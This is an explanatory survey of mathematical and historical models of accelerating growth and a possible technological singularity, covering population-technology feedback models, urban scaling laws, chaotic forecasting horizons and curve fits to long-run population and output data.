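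Sandberg connects Turchin's idea with *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), by the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. He lists self-replication, sexual reproduction and societies as further examples. If the pattern continued, part or all of humanity might become a super-organism, as Turchin and his colleague Cliff Joslyn proposed in 1989.

The discontinuity is in the kinds of things that exist, and the change need not be quick. For example, a world of cells comes to include animals, whose behaviour nobody could describe by listing what cells do on their own. Vinge used to think the rise of humankind was the best precedent for the singularity, but by 2010 he suspected that the Cambrian Explosion might be more like the present. About half a billion years ago, that event produced a great variety of complex life forms over millions of years. He thought the coming era could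 see as much variety and change in decades. He also asked what the unit of natural selection would be in the new era, and called this perhaps the most important issue for anyone hoping that the era will go well in the long run. A metasystem transition would change the answer, because selection would then act on the larger system as well as on its parts.

The model has remained qualitative because, as Sandberg explains, the transition is undefined without a detailed model of how the subsystems behave. For cells, such a model would have to include what a cell gains by staying attached to others, what it could gain by breaking away, and how the body restrains cells that multiply at its expense. One could then calculate when staying attached becomes the better strategy. For a future transition, nobody has measured the corresponding gains, and it isn't clear whether the parts would be people,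 firms, computer programs or states. The theory therefore can't predict when the transition would happen or how fast. Heylighen's *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* draws on Turchin but adds a feedback between technology and society, which makes his version a model of accelerating change.

Past transitions can still serve as analogies. They might show, for example, that long stable periods alternate with short bursts of change. Sandberg thinks a key question is whether similar circumstances lead to similar forms of organisation. If they don't, even understanding thoroughly how cells formed animals would reveal little about what people and machines might form. The vagueness also makes the claim hard to refute. Modern states already coordinate millions of specialised people who depend on them, so someone could argue that the transition to a super-organism happened long ago.

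### A limit to forecasting

Vinge's own singularity is a limit on what people can know. He reported in 1993 that science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set unknowable civilisations millions of years ahead, but now found that careful extrapolation led to the unknowable in the near future. In a 1995 interview in *Wired*, he said it was called a singularity because things would be "completely unknowable beyond that point". In 2010 he still thought that nobody knew any more about the world after the singularity, though he hoped the years before it would be easier to study. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) goes further and treats this limit to foresight as the discontinuity itself.

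Forecasts can also fail for reasons unrelated to superhuman minds. In a chapter on this problem in *The future of life and the future of our civilization*, the physicist Kay Hamacher objected that equations for the growth of knowledge and computing, such as those of the roboticist Hans Moravec, leave out competition, coordination problems and the allocation of resources. He turned instead to the cobweb model, which economists devised for farm prices. Farmers bring a quantity q to market, and demand determines its price, p = D(q). They use that price to decide how much to produce next year, so the next quantity is S⁻¹(p), the amount at which the supply curve S gives the price p. Repeating the two steps produces a series of quantities that may settle down, cycle or become chaotic.

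If the demand curve always falls and the supply curve always rises, the series can't be chaotic, because a high quantity always leads to a low one and a low one to a high one. Chaos requires at least one curve to bend back. For example, a communications service might become more valuable as more people join, until half the market has it, and then lose value as the market fills up. If q is the share of the market supplied, the price could be 2q for q up to a half and 2(1 − q) above that. If producers then supply a share equal to the price, the same formula gives the next quantity.

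Either way, a small error in q doubles at every step. An error of one in a million grows to about one in a thousand after 10 steps and 3 per cent after 15. After 20 steps it spans the whole range from 0 to 1, so a forecast made at the start is useless. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only 10 steps. The Lyapunov exponent is the rate at which such errors grow, and Hamacher used it to define a prediction horizon. Such horizons became more likely when he varied the model to imitate new products replacing old ones.

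The market share in this example doesn't grow. It stays between 0 and 1 and its average never changes, yet nobody can forecast it 20 steps ahead. By contrast, a quantity known to double every month changes very fast but stays predictable, because a 1 per cent error in the starting value remains a 1 per cent error. Fast growth and unpredictability can also occur together, as in Kendiukhov's model with random shocks, which has no typical growth path once growth becomes hyperbolic.

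The cobweb model may not describe technology well. Its producers plan by the latest price alone, and Dufresne and Vázquez-Abad, in *Cobweb Theorems with Production Lags and Price Forecasting*, found that prices become steadier when producers base their forecasts on a longer period. Chaos may also be temporary. *Toward a new AI winter* (2026) models supply, demand and investment as a technology spreads through a network. When the technology spreads faster, the model produces chaotic booms and busts that are hard to forecast, but demand eventually and predictably collapses to zero.

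A chaotic horizon is also a poor match for Vinge's wall. His wall stands at a particular date that gets closer every year, while the horizon in the cobweb example always stays 20 steps ahead of the latest measurement. A chaotic horizon can also approach gradually. If errors grow by 10 per cent at each step instead of doubling, they take about 145 steps to increase a million-fold, and the horizon moves closer as that rate rises. A limit to foresight is not new in itself, either. Sandberg notes that human experts are usually weak at long-term forecasting even without a singularity.

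The two limits also differ in how much they leave predictable. Someone who can't forecast the market share in year 20 still knows that it will lie between 0 and 1 and that, from almost any starting point, it will spend about a tenth of its time in each tenth of that range. Vinge expected people to lose this kind of knowledge too, because superhuman minds, which Hamacher's equations don't include, would change the rules that produce these averages.

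## Population, cities and new ideas

Economists call ideas nonrival because one person's use of an idea doesn't limit anyone else's. Once somebody has invented the plough, a million farmers can use it as easily as a hundred. Developing an invention takes the same resources however many people use it, so a larger population, with more potential inventors, gives everyone more ideas to use. If those ideas also raise the food supply, the population grows further and produces still more inventors. In its simplest form, this loop makes growth accelerate towards infinity, even without machines cleverer than people.

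### Kremer's model

In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) turned the loop into a growth model. Let L be the population, A the level of technology and Y total output. In the notation that Sandberg uses, the derivation has three steps:

1. Output depends on technology and labour: Y = Y₀(AL)^(1−α), where Y₀ is a constant and α lies between 0 and 1. Because the amount of land is fixed, doubling the workers less than doubles the output. With α = 1/3 it adds 59 per cent.
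2. Income per head stays at a subsistence level ȳ, so Y/L = ȳ. When technology improves, the population grows until people are as poor as before. Dividing the output equation by L gives Y₀A^(1−α)L^(−α) = ȳ, which makes L proportional to A^((1−α)/α). The population's percentage growth rate is therefore (1−α)/α times that of technology, or twice as high if α = 1/3.
3. Technology grows in proportion to population times technology: A′ = BLA. Everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, and each invention improves existing technology by a certain percentage. The growth rate of technology is therefore BL.

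Multiplying BL by (1−α)/α gives the growth rate of the population, and multiplying that by L gives the yearly increase:

L′ = [B(1−α)/α]L²

Doubling the population therefore doubles its growth rate. This is the equation X′ = gX^φ with φ = 2, which has a finite-time singularity. If α = 1/3 and 100 million people improve technology by 0.02 per cent a year, the population grows by 0.04 per cent a year at first and takes 1,250 years to double. The next doubling takes 625 years and the one after that about 312, so the population becomes infinite after 2,500 years.

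The second step is the Malthusian assumption, which *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) summarises as better technology leading to a larger but not significantly richer population. The third step seems harder to defend for individual countries, since China and India were populous for centuries without leading the world in research. Kremer applies the loop to the whole world because technology spreads between countries. Belgium, for example, is rich because it can use what people elsewhere have invented.

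If poverty makes people less inventive, extra people could slow technological progress by making everyone poorer. Kremer estimates that this would happen only if inventiveness rose faster than the cube of income. In his model, the population grows only because technology has already improved, so income and inventiveness per person don't fall as it grows.

Kremer also considered inventions that each add a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. If output is proportional to technology, the population growth rate then rises roughly as L^(2/3) instead of L. This lowers φ from 2 to about 1.67, which delays the singularity but doesn't prevent it.

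Another possibility is that technology accelerated by itself and population followed. To match the history of population, in which growth rates were roughly proportional to population size, technology's growth rate would have had to rise about eightfold each time technology doubled. According to Kremer, technology did double after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise by anything close to that much.

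Falling fertility breaks the loop, but the simple model leaves it out. In the model, the population adjusts instantly to every improvement, but people can have only so many children. If the population can grow by at most 2 per cent a year, the example above reaches that limit at 5 billion people, 50 years before the singularity. From then on, the population can't grow fast enough to keep up with technology, so income per head rises.

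In Kremer's fuller model, income rises slowly from the start, because each increase in population growth requires a slightly higher income. He assumes that people have more surviving children as they escape extreme poverty, but fewer once they are well off, when their time is worth more and they spend more on education. Population growth therefore eventually peaks and declines. The acceleration depends on income staying near subsistence, but it eventually raises income above that level because births no longer keep pace with inventions. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) studies a growth model with a similar history, in which living standards barely rise for thousands of years and then increase sharply in less than two centuries.

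In Kremer's model, technology can keep advancing after the population loop ends, but how fast depends on how many children rich people have and how hard new ideas are to find. If each invention still adds a fixed percentage to technology and the population levels off, technology grows exponentially. If the population instead keeps growing even at high incomes, the growth rate of income rises without limit. If inventions become harder to make as technology advances, steady population growth produces only steady technological growth.

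### Korotayev's equations and Heylighen's reading of them

Korotayev (2005), in *A Compact Macromodel of World System Evolution*, gave the population time to catch up with technology. With N for population and T for technology, his equations, in the letters that Heylighen uses, are

N′ = a(bT − N)N

T′ = cNT

The first is a logistic equation in which the population limit depends on technology. Technology at level T can support bT people, and the population grows while it is below that number. The second equation is the same as Kremer's third step.

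Korotayev and Markov illustrate the loop with a population that grows from 10 million to 100 million. Technology must have improved about tenfold to support so many people. Ten times as many inventors are now improving ten times as much technology, so the population gains 100 times as many people each year.

The delay does not prevent a singularity. Substituting one equation into the other shows that the population settles at a fixed fraction of its ceiling, a/(a + c), and then follows N′ = cN². If c is a quarter of a, for example, the population stays at 80 per cent of the ceiling while both grow towards infinity. This can happen because the growth rate, a(bT − N), has no biological maximum and keeps rising as the ceiling moves further above the population. The equations therefore contain nothing that could stop the feedback, and Korotayev explicitly left the transition to smaller families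 outside the scope of his article.

Heylighen interprets the equations as a feedback between people and the medium they share. By medium he means the tools, institutions and means of communication that one person can change and others can then use. He calls this indirect cooperation stigmergy, a term from the study of insects. Most contributors to a Wikipedia article, for example, never meet, but each starts from the text that others have left. A better medium spreads innovations faster, and some of those innovations improve the medium. Heylighen estimates that a courier on horseback carried a letter at about 0.03 bits per second, while fibre-optic cables transmit billions.

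This gives a reason to assume that everyone's inventions add to a common stock. It also suggests an effect missing from Korotayev's equations, which treat c as constant. If a better medium makes each person more inventive, c rises with T, and the loop is stronger than T′ = cNT implies.

Heylighen needs this stronger loop because population growth stopped following the hyperbolic trend after about 1962. He explains the change using a distinction from biology, in which having many offspring quickly works best when life is short and dangerous, while having few and investing more in each works best when life is safe. Healthier and better-educated people can then innovate more, and their innovations further improve health and education. In his view, hyperbolic growth now continues in what he calls "human potential" rather than in the number of people, and he extrapolates it to a singularity around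 2040.

Heylighen's explanation of smaller families is plausible, but it doesn't imply that technology will still grow hyperbolically. With a constant population, T′ = cNT produces only exponential growth. The model still reaches a singularity only if inventiveness per person keeps rising with technology, for instance as a small positive power of T. Some ways of becoming more inventive have obvious limits, since time spent in education can't exceed a person's lifespan. Heylighen admits that human potential is difficult to quantify, so his claim is hard to test.

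### Taagepera's model with resources that run out

The political scientist Rein Taagepera had linked population and technology in 1976, long before Kremer and Korotayev. Taagepera (2014), in *A world population growth model*, notes that they later devised the simplest case of his model again. In the general case, population and technology follow

P′ = kTⁿP

T′ = hP^mT

where P is the population. Together they make P′ proportional to P^(m+1), so any positive m produces a singularity. Taagepera suggests that m should equal 1 if only the number of innovators matters and exceed 1 if they stimulate one another.

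In 1979 he added a stock of non-renewable resources, R. As Sandberg gives the equations, population and technology now follow

P′ = k₀[1 − e^(−aTⁿ)] · [1 − P/K] · P, with K = fT^q · R/(R + C)

T′ = h[P/(U + P)]^m · T

The first square bracket raises the growth rate as technology improves, up to a maximum of k₀. K is the number of people the Earth can support. It rises with technology and is hardly affected by depletion while R is much larger than the constant C. When R has fallen to C, K is half what it would be with unlimited resources. In the technology equation, extra people speed up progress while the population is far below a characteristic size U. Above that size, extra people make little difference, and technology grows at a constant rate h.

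Taagepera tried two assumptions about how fast people use up R. In one, consumption per head rises with technology until it levels off, so a population that doesn't shrink must eventually exhaust the stock. In the other, consumption per head rises until technology reaches a level V and then falls, because advanced societies recycle most of their materials. The stock has a chance of lasting only under the second assumption.

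At first, with few people, simple technology and plentiful resources, growth is hyperbolic. What happens next depends on which of these conditions fails first:

- If resources run short, the population levels off and then probably declines.
- If recycling or stable consumption per head comes first, hyperbolic growth continues until either the resources run short or the population becomes large.
- If the population passes U while resources are still plentiful, technology grows exponentially and the population doubly exponentially.

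Even doubly exponential growth can't last in these equations, because the population's growth rate approaches the limit k₀. Taagepera therefore found no finite-time singularity, but he found crises in which growth switches from one pattern to another, possibly very quickly. The same loop can lead to decline or to a further surge, depending on whether people learn to recycle before they run out of materials. *A global model of population-resource interaction* (Badger, 2003) later combined technology and resources in another pair of equations. When Badger fitted them to twentieth-century data, the modelled world population peaked and declined, then stabilised slightly above its lowest point.

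Taagepera's 2014 model replaces depletable resources with a limit on space. Technology raises the number of people that the Earth can support, up to a ceiling that he puts at about 10.2 billion. The ceiling has little effect until late because technology keeps making room for more people, so growth accelerates for centuries and then slows abruptly. In an ordinary logistic curve, growth from 10 to 25 per cent of the ceiling takes as long as growth from 75 to 90 per cent. In Taagepera's curve, the earlier stretch takes 120 years, from 1822 to 1942, and the later one takes only 26, from 2019 to 2045.

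Lack of room is a doubtful explanation for the actual slowdown. Taagepera himself says his curve doesn't identify the process, and he mentions higher living standards and contraception as the specific causes. These causes fit Kremer's account much better, in which growth slows because people have become richer and want fewer children.

### Cities that have to keep innovating

Kremer's basic equation gives everyone the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. The economist Simon Kuznets had argued that large populations make each person more inventive, because they allow closer intellectual contact and more specialisation, and he cited the concentration of innovation in cities. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, measured this kind of effect by comparing cities of different sizes within the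 same country. They fitted the equation

Y = Y₀N^β

where N is a city's population and Y is, for example, its yearly number of patents. If β is above 1, a city twice as large has more than twice as many. The last column of the table follows from their exponents.

| Quantity | Where and when | β | Amount per head in a city twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| New patents | US, 2001 | 1.27 | 21% more |
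| New AIDS cases | US, 2002–03 | 1.23 | 17% more |
| Serious crimes | US, 2003 | 1.16 | 12% more |
| Total wages | US, 2002 | 1.12 | 9% more |
| Household water use | China, 2002 | 1.01 | About the same |
| Length of electrical cables | Germany, 2002 | 0.87 | 9% less |
| Petrol stations | US, 2001 | 0.77 | 15% fewer |

As a city grows, its wealth, innovation, crime and disease all grow faster than its population. Infrastructure grows more slowly than the population because people share it. Pedestrians also walk faster in larger cities, by about 23 per cent for a tenfold increase in population. Among animals, the pace of life slows with size, so an elephant's heart beats more slowly than a mouse's.

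Bettencourt and colleagues then derived a growth equation. A city spends its resources Y on maintaining the people it has, at a cost of R each per year, and on adding new ones, at a cost of E each. Hence Y = RN + EN′, which gives

N′ = (Y₀/E)N^β − (R/E)N

With β below 1, maintenance eventually uses all of the city's income and growth stops. With β = 1 and a surplus, growth is exponential. With β above 1, income per head rises with the city's size while maintenance per head does not, so if the city starts with a surplus, its growth rate keeps rising and its size in the model becomes infinite at a finite date.

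No city can reach the singularity, because it would need unlimited resources. Scarcity lowers income or raises costs, and once maintenance costs more than the city earns, the population shrinks. Because of increasing returns, a smaller population also earns less per head. With β = 1.2, losing a tenth of its people lowers a city's income per head by about 2 per cent, which widens the deficit and shrinks the population further. The growth equation therefore predicts collapse unless a major innovation relieves the scarcity and starts a new cycle of growth.

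The new cycle starts with more people than the last, so scarcity returns sooner. If maintenance is a small part of spending and the innovation restores conditions as favourable as before, the time to the singularity is proportional to 1/N^(β−1). With β = 1.2, a tenfold increase in N divides this time by 10^0.2, or about 1.6, so a city ten times as large must innovate about 1.6 times as often.

Suppose a city of one million needs a major innovation after 50 years and grows tenfold between innovations. The intervals last 50, 32, 20, 13 and 8 years and so on, and the infinite series adds up to about 135 years. Innovations therefore postpone the collapse only if their rate goes to infinity. The loop breaks if one comes too late, and the growth equation does not guarantee that each will come on time.

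At realistic sizes, however, the predicted acceleration is mild. In this example the city would have ten billion people after four intervals, more than now live on Earth. A city of 32 million, about as large as cities get, must innovate only twice as often as a city of one million. Bettencourt and colleagues tested the prediction on the history of New York and found successively shorter bursts of accelerating growth, separated by brief slowdowns. Their best fit was β = 1.09, at which a city ten times as large must innovate only 1.23 times as often. This evidence comes from only one city, and much of its growth came from immigration, which cannot increase the world's population.

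Researchers also dispute whether β exceeds 1. In *A unified theory of urban living* (2010), Bettencourt and West acknowledged that it was unclear whether extremely fast-developing cities, as in China or India, showed the same economies of scale. The statistician Cosma Shalizi objected in *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies* (2011) that a city's total income is bound to rise with its population, so a close fit to totals is weak evidence for any particular exponent. When he analysed income per head in American cities instead, size explained little of the variation, and a logarithmic curve fitted about as well as a power law. If income per head rises like log N, total income is proportional to N log N, and the growth equation no longer has a singularity.

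In *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws* (2015), Elsa Arcaute and colleagues drew the boundaries of English and Welsh cities in thousands of ways. Most of the quantities they examined grew in proportion to population, and where they did not, the exponent varied considerably with the boundaries. The growth equation also assumes that a growing city moves along the curve that connects small cities with large ones in a given year. In *From global scaling to the dynamics of individual cities* (2018), Jules Depersin and Marc Barthelemy tested this assumption using traffic delays in 101 American cities over about three decades, and found that individual cities did not follow the common curve as they grew.

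## Fits to the historical record

In Kremer's model, people produce ideas and ideas support more people, so growth should have been slowest when the world had the fewest people and was poorest. Researchers have checked this against estimates of population and output going back thousands or even millions of years. Several of the curves they fitted to these estimates reach infinity in the first half of this century.

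### Doomsday in November 2026

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. They fitted the curve

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the population and t the date in years. The denominator reaches zero on 13 November 2026, so the population becomes infinite on that day. This is hyperbolic growth with φ = 2.01, almost exactly the exponent that Kremer later derived from his theory. The typical error was 7 per cent, which is small for a curve that covers two thousand years. The curve does badly before that, since it puts the first lone human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

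The table compares the formula with the United Nations' mid-year estimates, in billions of people.

| Year | Formula | United Nations |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | 480 | 8.3 |

The fit failed from about 1970, when population growth stopped accelerating, but this did not show in the totals for a quarter of a century because population in 1970 was well ahead of the formula. In 1987 the cyberneticist Stuart Umpleby published an article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead in 1994. Judged by the totals alone, the formula seemed to improve, because its error shrank from about 10 per cent in 1970 to 4 per cent in 1990. The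 failure was clearer in the growth rates. By 2000 the formula required growth of 3.7 per cent a year, and the actual rate was about 1.3 per cent.

Kremer tested growth rates directly, using population estimates for the past million years. He calculated the average growth rate between each date and the next and compared it with the population at the start of the interval. With φ = 2, the growth rate should be proportional to population. Roodman (2020) reports in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that Kremer found growth rates rising as population to the power 1.03 in one regression, and 1.22 in another that stopped at 1960. These results agree well with the theory, but the relation has since reversed. World population has more than doubled since 1970, while its growth rate has more than halved.

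The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza tried to keep the hyperbola and remove the infinity. With φ = 2, the number of people added each year is C/(T − t)², where C is a constant. Kapitza changed this to

C / [(T − t)² + τ²]

where τ is a few decades, because people can't reproduce arbitrarily fast. Centuries before T the two formulas give nearly the same result. Close to T, the yearly addition reaches a peak and then declines as it rose, which produces an S-shaped curve. According to Sandberg, Kapitza put the inflexion point in 2000. The symmetry of the curve then implies a final population twice that of 2000, or about 12 billion.

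Kapitza's amended curve has described population growth fairly well so far. The UN estimates that the world's population grew by the most people per year between the late 1980s and the early 2010s, and its demographers expect the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. But Kapitza had already seen growth slow when he amended the curve, so his success is much less impressive than a forecast made in 1960 would have been.

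### A power law with accelerating waves

Johansen and Sornette kept the singularity at time T, fitting powers of T − t to world population, economic output and stock market indices, but they allowed the exponent to be a complex number. The real part of the exponent makes the curve accelerate towards T, while the imaginary part adds waves of the form cos(ω log(T − t)), which complete a cycle each time T − t shrinks by a fixed factor. If that factor is two, the crests could fall 400, 200, 100, 50 and 25 years before T.

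The timing of the waves, like the steepness of the curve, should help to locate T. Johansen and Sornette estimated T at about 2052. They justified the waves by analogy with physics, where similar oscillations occur before a material breaks. They concluded that the present era will end irreversibly and that no innovation of the familiar kind can prevent this, because innovation drives the growth towards the singularity.

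The same method gives different dates for different data. Sandberg cites work by the astrophysicist Laurent Nottale and colleagues, who found an accelerating series of this kind in the main economic crises of Western civilisation, with a singularity in about 2080. The waves also add three adjustable constants (height, frequency and starting point), so the curve will fit better even if history contains no such waves.

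### Roodman's random-growth model

Economic growth slowed at about the same time as population growth. *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post based on the economist Brad De Long's estimates, lists how long world output took to double, starting in the year 0. The first doubling took 1,000 years, and the next took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. The 15-year doubling ended in 1975, the following one took 20 years, and the one after that took even longer.

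Roodman wanted to know whether a slowdown like this could be mere bad luck within a longer acceleration. He multiplied estimates of population by estimates of income per head to get world output since 10,000 BCE. In his model, the growth rate of output Y at any moment is roughly

sY^B + δ + a random shock

where s and δ are constants and B equals φ − 1. A shock changes output and therefore all later growth, so one epidemic could delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. Roodman then looked for the constants that make each observation most probable, given the one before it. His preferred estimate is B = 0.55, or φ = 1.55, with output reaching infinity in a median year of 2047.

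The result depends on where the data start. Adding estimates back to one million BCE moved the median date to 2041, or to 2060 with data for every year since 1950 instead of one year per decade. Starting from the output of a million years ago, the version with yearly data gives humanity a 98 per cent chance of never taking off. For population alone, the median date is 2175. The model works worst for income per head, which is what most people mean by economic progress, because its typical simulated history explodes before 6600 BCE.

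Roodman tested the fit by checking where each observation fell in the range the model predicted for it. Output was increasingly high in that range in 1820, 1870 and 1913, but its position in the range has steadily fallen since 1960. Independent random shocks shouldn't produce such long runs in one direction, so the model fails to capture something about both the Industrial Revolution and the recent slowdown.

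The predicted date also moves later as data are added. Roodman's model gives a median explosion date of 2031 when fitted to data up to 2000, and 2047 when fitted to data up to 2019. A sixteen-year delay from nineteen more years of data is hard to reconcile with a fixed date that the world is approaching.

He does not expect output to become infinite. When he added natural resources to a related model without random shocks, and let economic activity use them up, output fell to zero just as it was about to explode. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and that it could shoot up or collapse.

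### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson took the opposite approach to the same kind of data. In Hanson (1998), *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, growth does not accelerate steadily. The economy grows exponentially for a long time in one mode, then switches to a much faster one. Hanson fitted 54 estimates of world output over two million years and found three modes:

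| Mode | Doubling time | Begins to dominate | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BCE | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | More than 9.2 |

World output has never doubled in 6.3 years, the doubling time Hanson estimates for the industrial mode. The estimate comes from how he combines the modes. If x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new one, total output is (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). When a is large, the faster mode takes over almost at once. When a is close to zero, the two modes blend for a long time and total output grows at a rate between theirs. Hanson estimates a at 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and only 0.094 for industry, which helped farming and received workers from it. He therefore placed the world of 2000, when output doubled about every 15 years,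 in the middle of a slow transition.

The modes had an average error of 1.7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But the modes also had the advantage of eight adjustable constants (three starting levels, three growth rates and two values of *a*), whereas a hyperbola has at most three.

More recent data are a fairer test. Hanson's formula implies that world output should have grown by slightly more than 5 per cent a year between 2000 and 2019, enough to double in about 13 years. It took 19 years by Roodman's figures. Part of the gap arises because Hanson used De Long's series, which adds extra growth for new and better goods, but the doubling would still have taken about 16 years with the same adjustment. Growth is therefore approaching a 6.3-year doubling time later than the formula predicts, if at all.

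Hanson forecast the next mode by assuming that the doubling time would shrink by about the same factor as in earlier transitions. Farming grew about 250 times faster than hunting, and industry about 140 times faster than farming. He also used the step from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human hunting societies, a factor of about 150. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these factors gives a next doubling time of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.

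The date of the next growth mode is less certain. If the industrial mode lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting gave dates from 2067 to 2120. In an illustration where the new mode becomes noticeable in 2041, the economy grows by a larger factor in the following six years than in the previous two million years.

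These numbers are much less precise than they look. *Long-Run Growth Trends*, an earlier message that Hanson posted in June 1998, gave an expected doubling time of between one month and four years. A simpler model in the later paper, which adds four exponentials together, gives anything from about 18 days to four years. When Hanson tested both models on the data up to 1900, the simpler one predicted a 35-fold increase in output during the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, but the version with three blended modes predicted only a 22-fold increase. All these forecasts rest on two or three past transitions, one of which involves brain size rather than economic output.

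Roodman points out that the modes would still produce a singularity if they continued forever. If each mode lasted nine doublings and was 150 times faster than the last, the industrial mode would take 57 years, the next 20 weeks and the one after that 22 hours, so infinitely many modes would fit into less than 58 years. Hanson thought an infinite series unreasonable and expected physical limits to end it within a few decades of the next transition. His dispute with those who fit hyperbolas is therefore mostly about the path growth takes. On a hyperbola, growth rates should rise visibly for decades before the explosion, whereas a new mode could begin after a long period of steady growth.

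### Counting turning points

Other writers date important events and study the gaps between them. François Meyer did this in 1947 with four dates (4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 CE and 1750 CE). The intervals between them shrink by a factor of about 2.5 each time.

The astronomer Gerald Hawkins used five dates for what he called mindsteps, or fundamental changes in how people see the world. His formula for the year of the nth mindstep is

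M = −30,629 + 98,048 × (1/4 + 1/4² + … + 1/4ⁿ)

Each gap between dates is a quarter of the one before. The formula gives 1543, when Copernicus published his theory that the Earth goes round the Sun, and 1926, when Robert Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket. The next dates are 2021, 2045 and 2051, and the series converges in 2053. The formula has three constants and only five data points to fit, so a close fit is very weak evidence for it. The prediction for 2021 is also nearly impossible to test. Nothing that year obviously changed how people think. A supporter could nominate the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, but almost any year has an equally good candidate.

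Modis's logistic curve and Kurzweil's accelerating one came from the same list of turning points. Modis assumed that the jump in complexity at each turning point is inversely proportional to the time until the next. An event followed ten years later by another therefore counts a hundred times as much as one followed a thousand years later. This makes the curve very sensitive to how finely the list divides recent history. Listing the computer and the internet as two events instead of one creates a short gap and thus a large jump. In 2006 Modis criticised Kurzweil's method and questioned whether the data were independent.

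The anthropologist Robert Aunger tried to choose events by a stricter rule, counting only new mechanisms for controlling the flow of energy through a system. He found that the gaps between them had shrunk according to a power law, and predicted that the next transition would begin near 2010 and last 20 to 25 years. But the lengths of the transitions had stopped shrinking during the past century, and Aunger argued that this plateau ruled out a technological singularity. The physicist David LePoire fitted logistic curves to the history of physics and found a singularity in the past, with the midpoint in 1925.

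Sandberg warns that people remember recent events better and find them more dramatic. This bias alone can make a singularity appear in the data. Suppose that important events happen at a constant rate, but people forget most of the older ones and list only those of 10, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 years ago. The gaps between listed events then shrink almost hyperbolically towards the present, and the apparent singularity falls on the day somebody writes the list. Cherry-picking, deliberate or not, makes this worse, and people who already believe in a certain kind of singularity are more likely to look for a curve that has one.

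### How much the ancient data can bear

Population series don't require anyone to decide which events were important, but their ancient figures are largely guesswork. Published estimates rarely differ by more than 30 per cent, but this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because, as Roodman explains, authors have copied and adjusted one another's figures. The uncertainty range in one widely used database is plus or minus 25 per cent for 1700, 75 per cent for the year 1 and 100 per cent for 10,000 BCE.

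One of Hanson's earliest data points, a published estimate of half a million people for about 750,000 BCE, shows how fragile such series are. Roodman checked the source and found that its population density and land area multiply to almost 10 million, more than twice the figure for 10,000 BCE. If the larger figure were right, the population would have shrunk over a period in which Hanson's model has it doubling about three times.

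Ancient output is even less certain, because researchers calculate it from population with an assumption about income. De Long inferred income from population growth, using a relation he found in nineteenth- and early twentieth-century data. His estimates of income per head rise from 404 to 494 dollars during the first millennium, while those of the economic historian Angus Maddison, which Roodman used, fall from 467 to 453. For many dates before 1500, Roodman assumed that income rose and fell with population. A fit to ancient output is therefore largely another fit to ancient population.

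Roodman tested whether such errors matter by raising or lowering all his estimates, with the largest changes for the oldest. The median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. This covers the possibility that everyone has overestimated or underestimated the ancient world, but it doesn't show what would happen if the errors hid separate bursts of growth.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel rejects the claim that, until the twentieth century, the growth rate was roughly proportional to output. He argues that Kremer's regressions show only that population growth has increased, which everyone already knew. Three eras with a constant growth rate in each would also produce a rising line in these regressions if growth was faster in each era than in the one before. He adds that radiocarbon dates suggest that farming set off separate accelerations in separate regions.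 He thinks it most likely that growth within each era was irregular but stayed below a rough ceiling, which rose in the next era.

In the discussion below the post, Roodman replied that Garfinkel had tested the wrong claim. Strict proportionality requires B = 1, but any B above zero gives a singularity. Roodman also defended Kremer, who had checked whether the errors in his regressions were independent. He argued that without such a check, one could fit any curve and call the differences noise. He conceded that growth may have accelerated in episodes and that those episodes may all be over.

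Roodman is right about the exponent, but Garfinkel's objection still applies when B = 0.55, because that curve also assumes that growth was already speeding up before the Industrial Revolution, and the data are too poor to establish that. *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (Nielsen, 2015) fitted hyperbolas to world and regional output and found no take-off, whereas Roodman's model cannot fully account for how fast output grew in the nineteenth century. Nielsen and Roodman both relied on Maddison's estimates.

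Data selection also affects simple charts. Slate Star Codex's *1960*, a widely read essay, claimed that economic progress had always followed a nearly straight line toward the early twenty-first century, when doubling times would reach zero. A reader objected that the chart omitted points near the year 0 and in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, as well as periods when output fell.

Several curves can fit even good data. *End of the world in 2026?* observes that a population curve of von Foerster's type also fits reasonably well if doomsday is set around 2100 and the exponent is 1.17 instead of 0.99. Statistics on modern productivity are far better, and Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, found strong evidence that productivity rises by a constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage. That corresponds to φ = 0, although growth theory usually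 assumes φ = 1.

### Why the record cannot test an intelligence explosion

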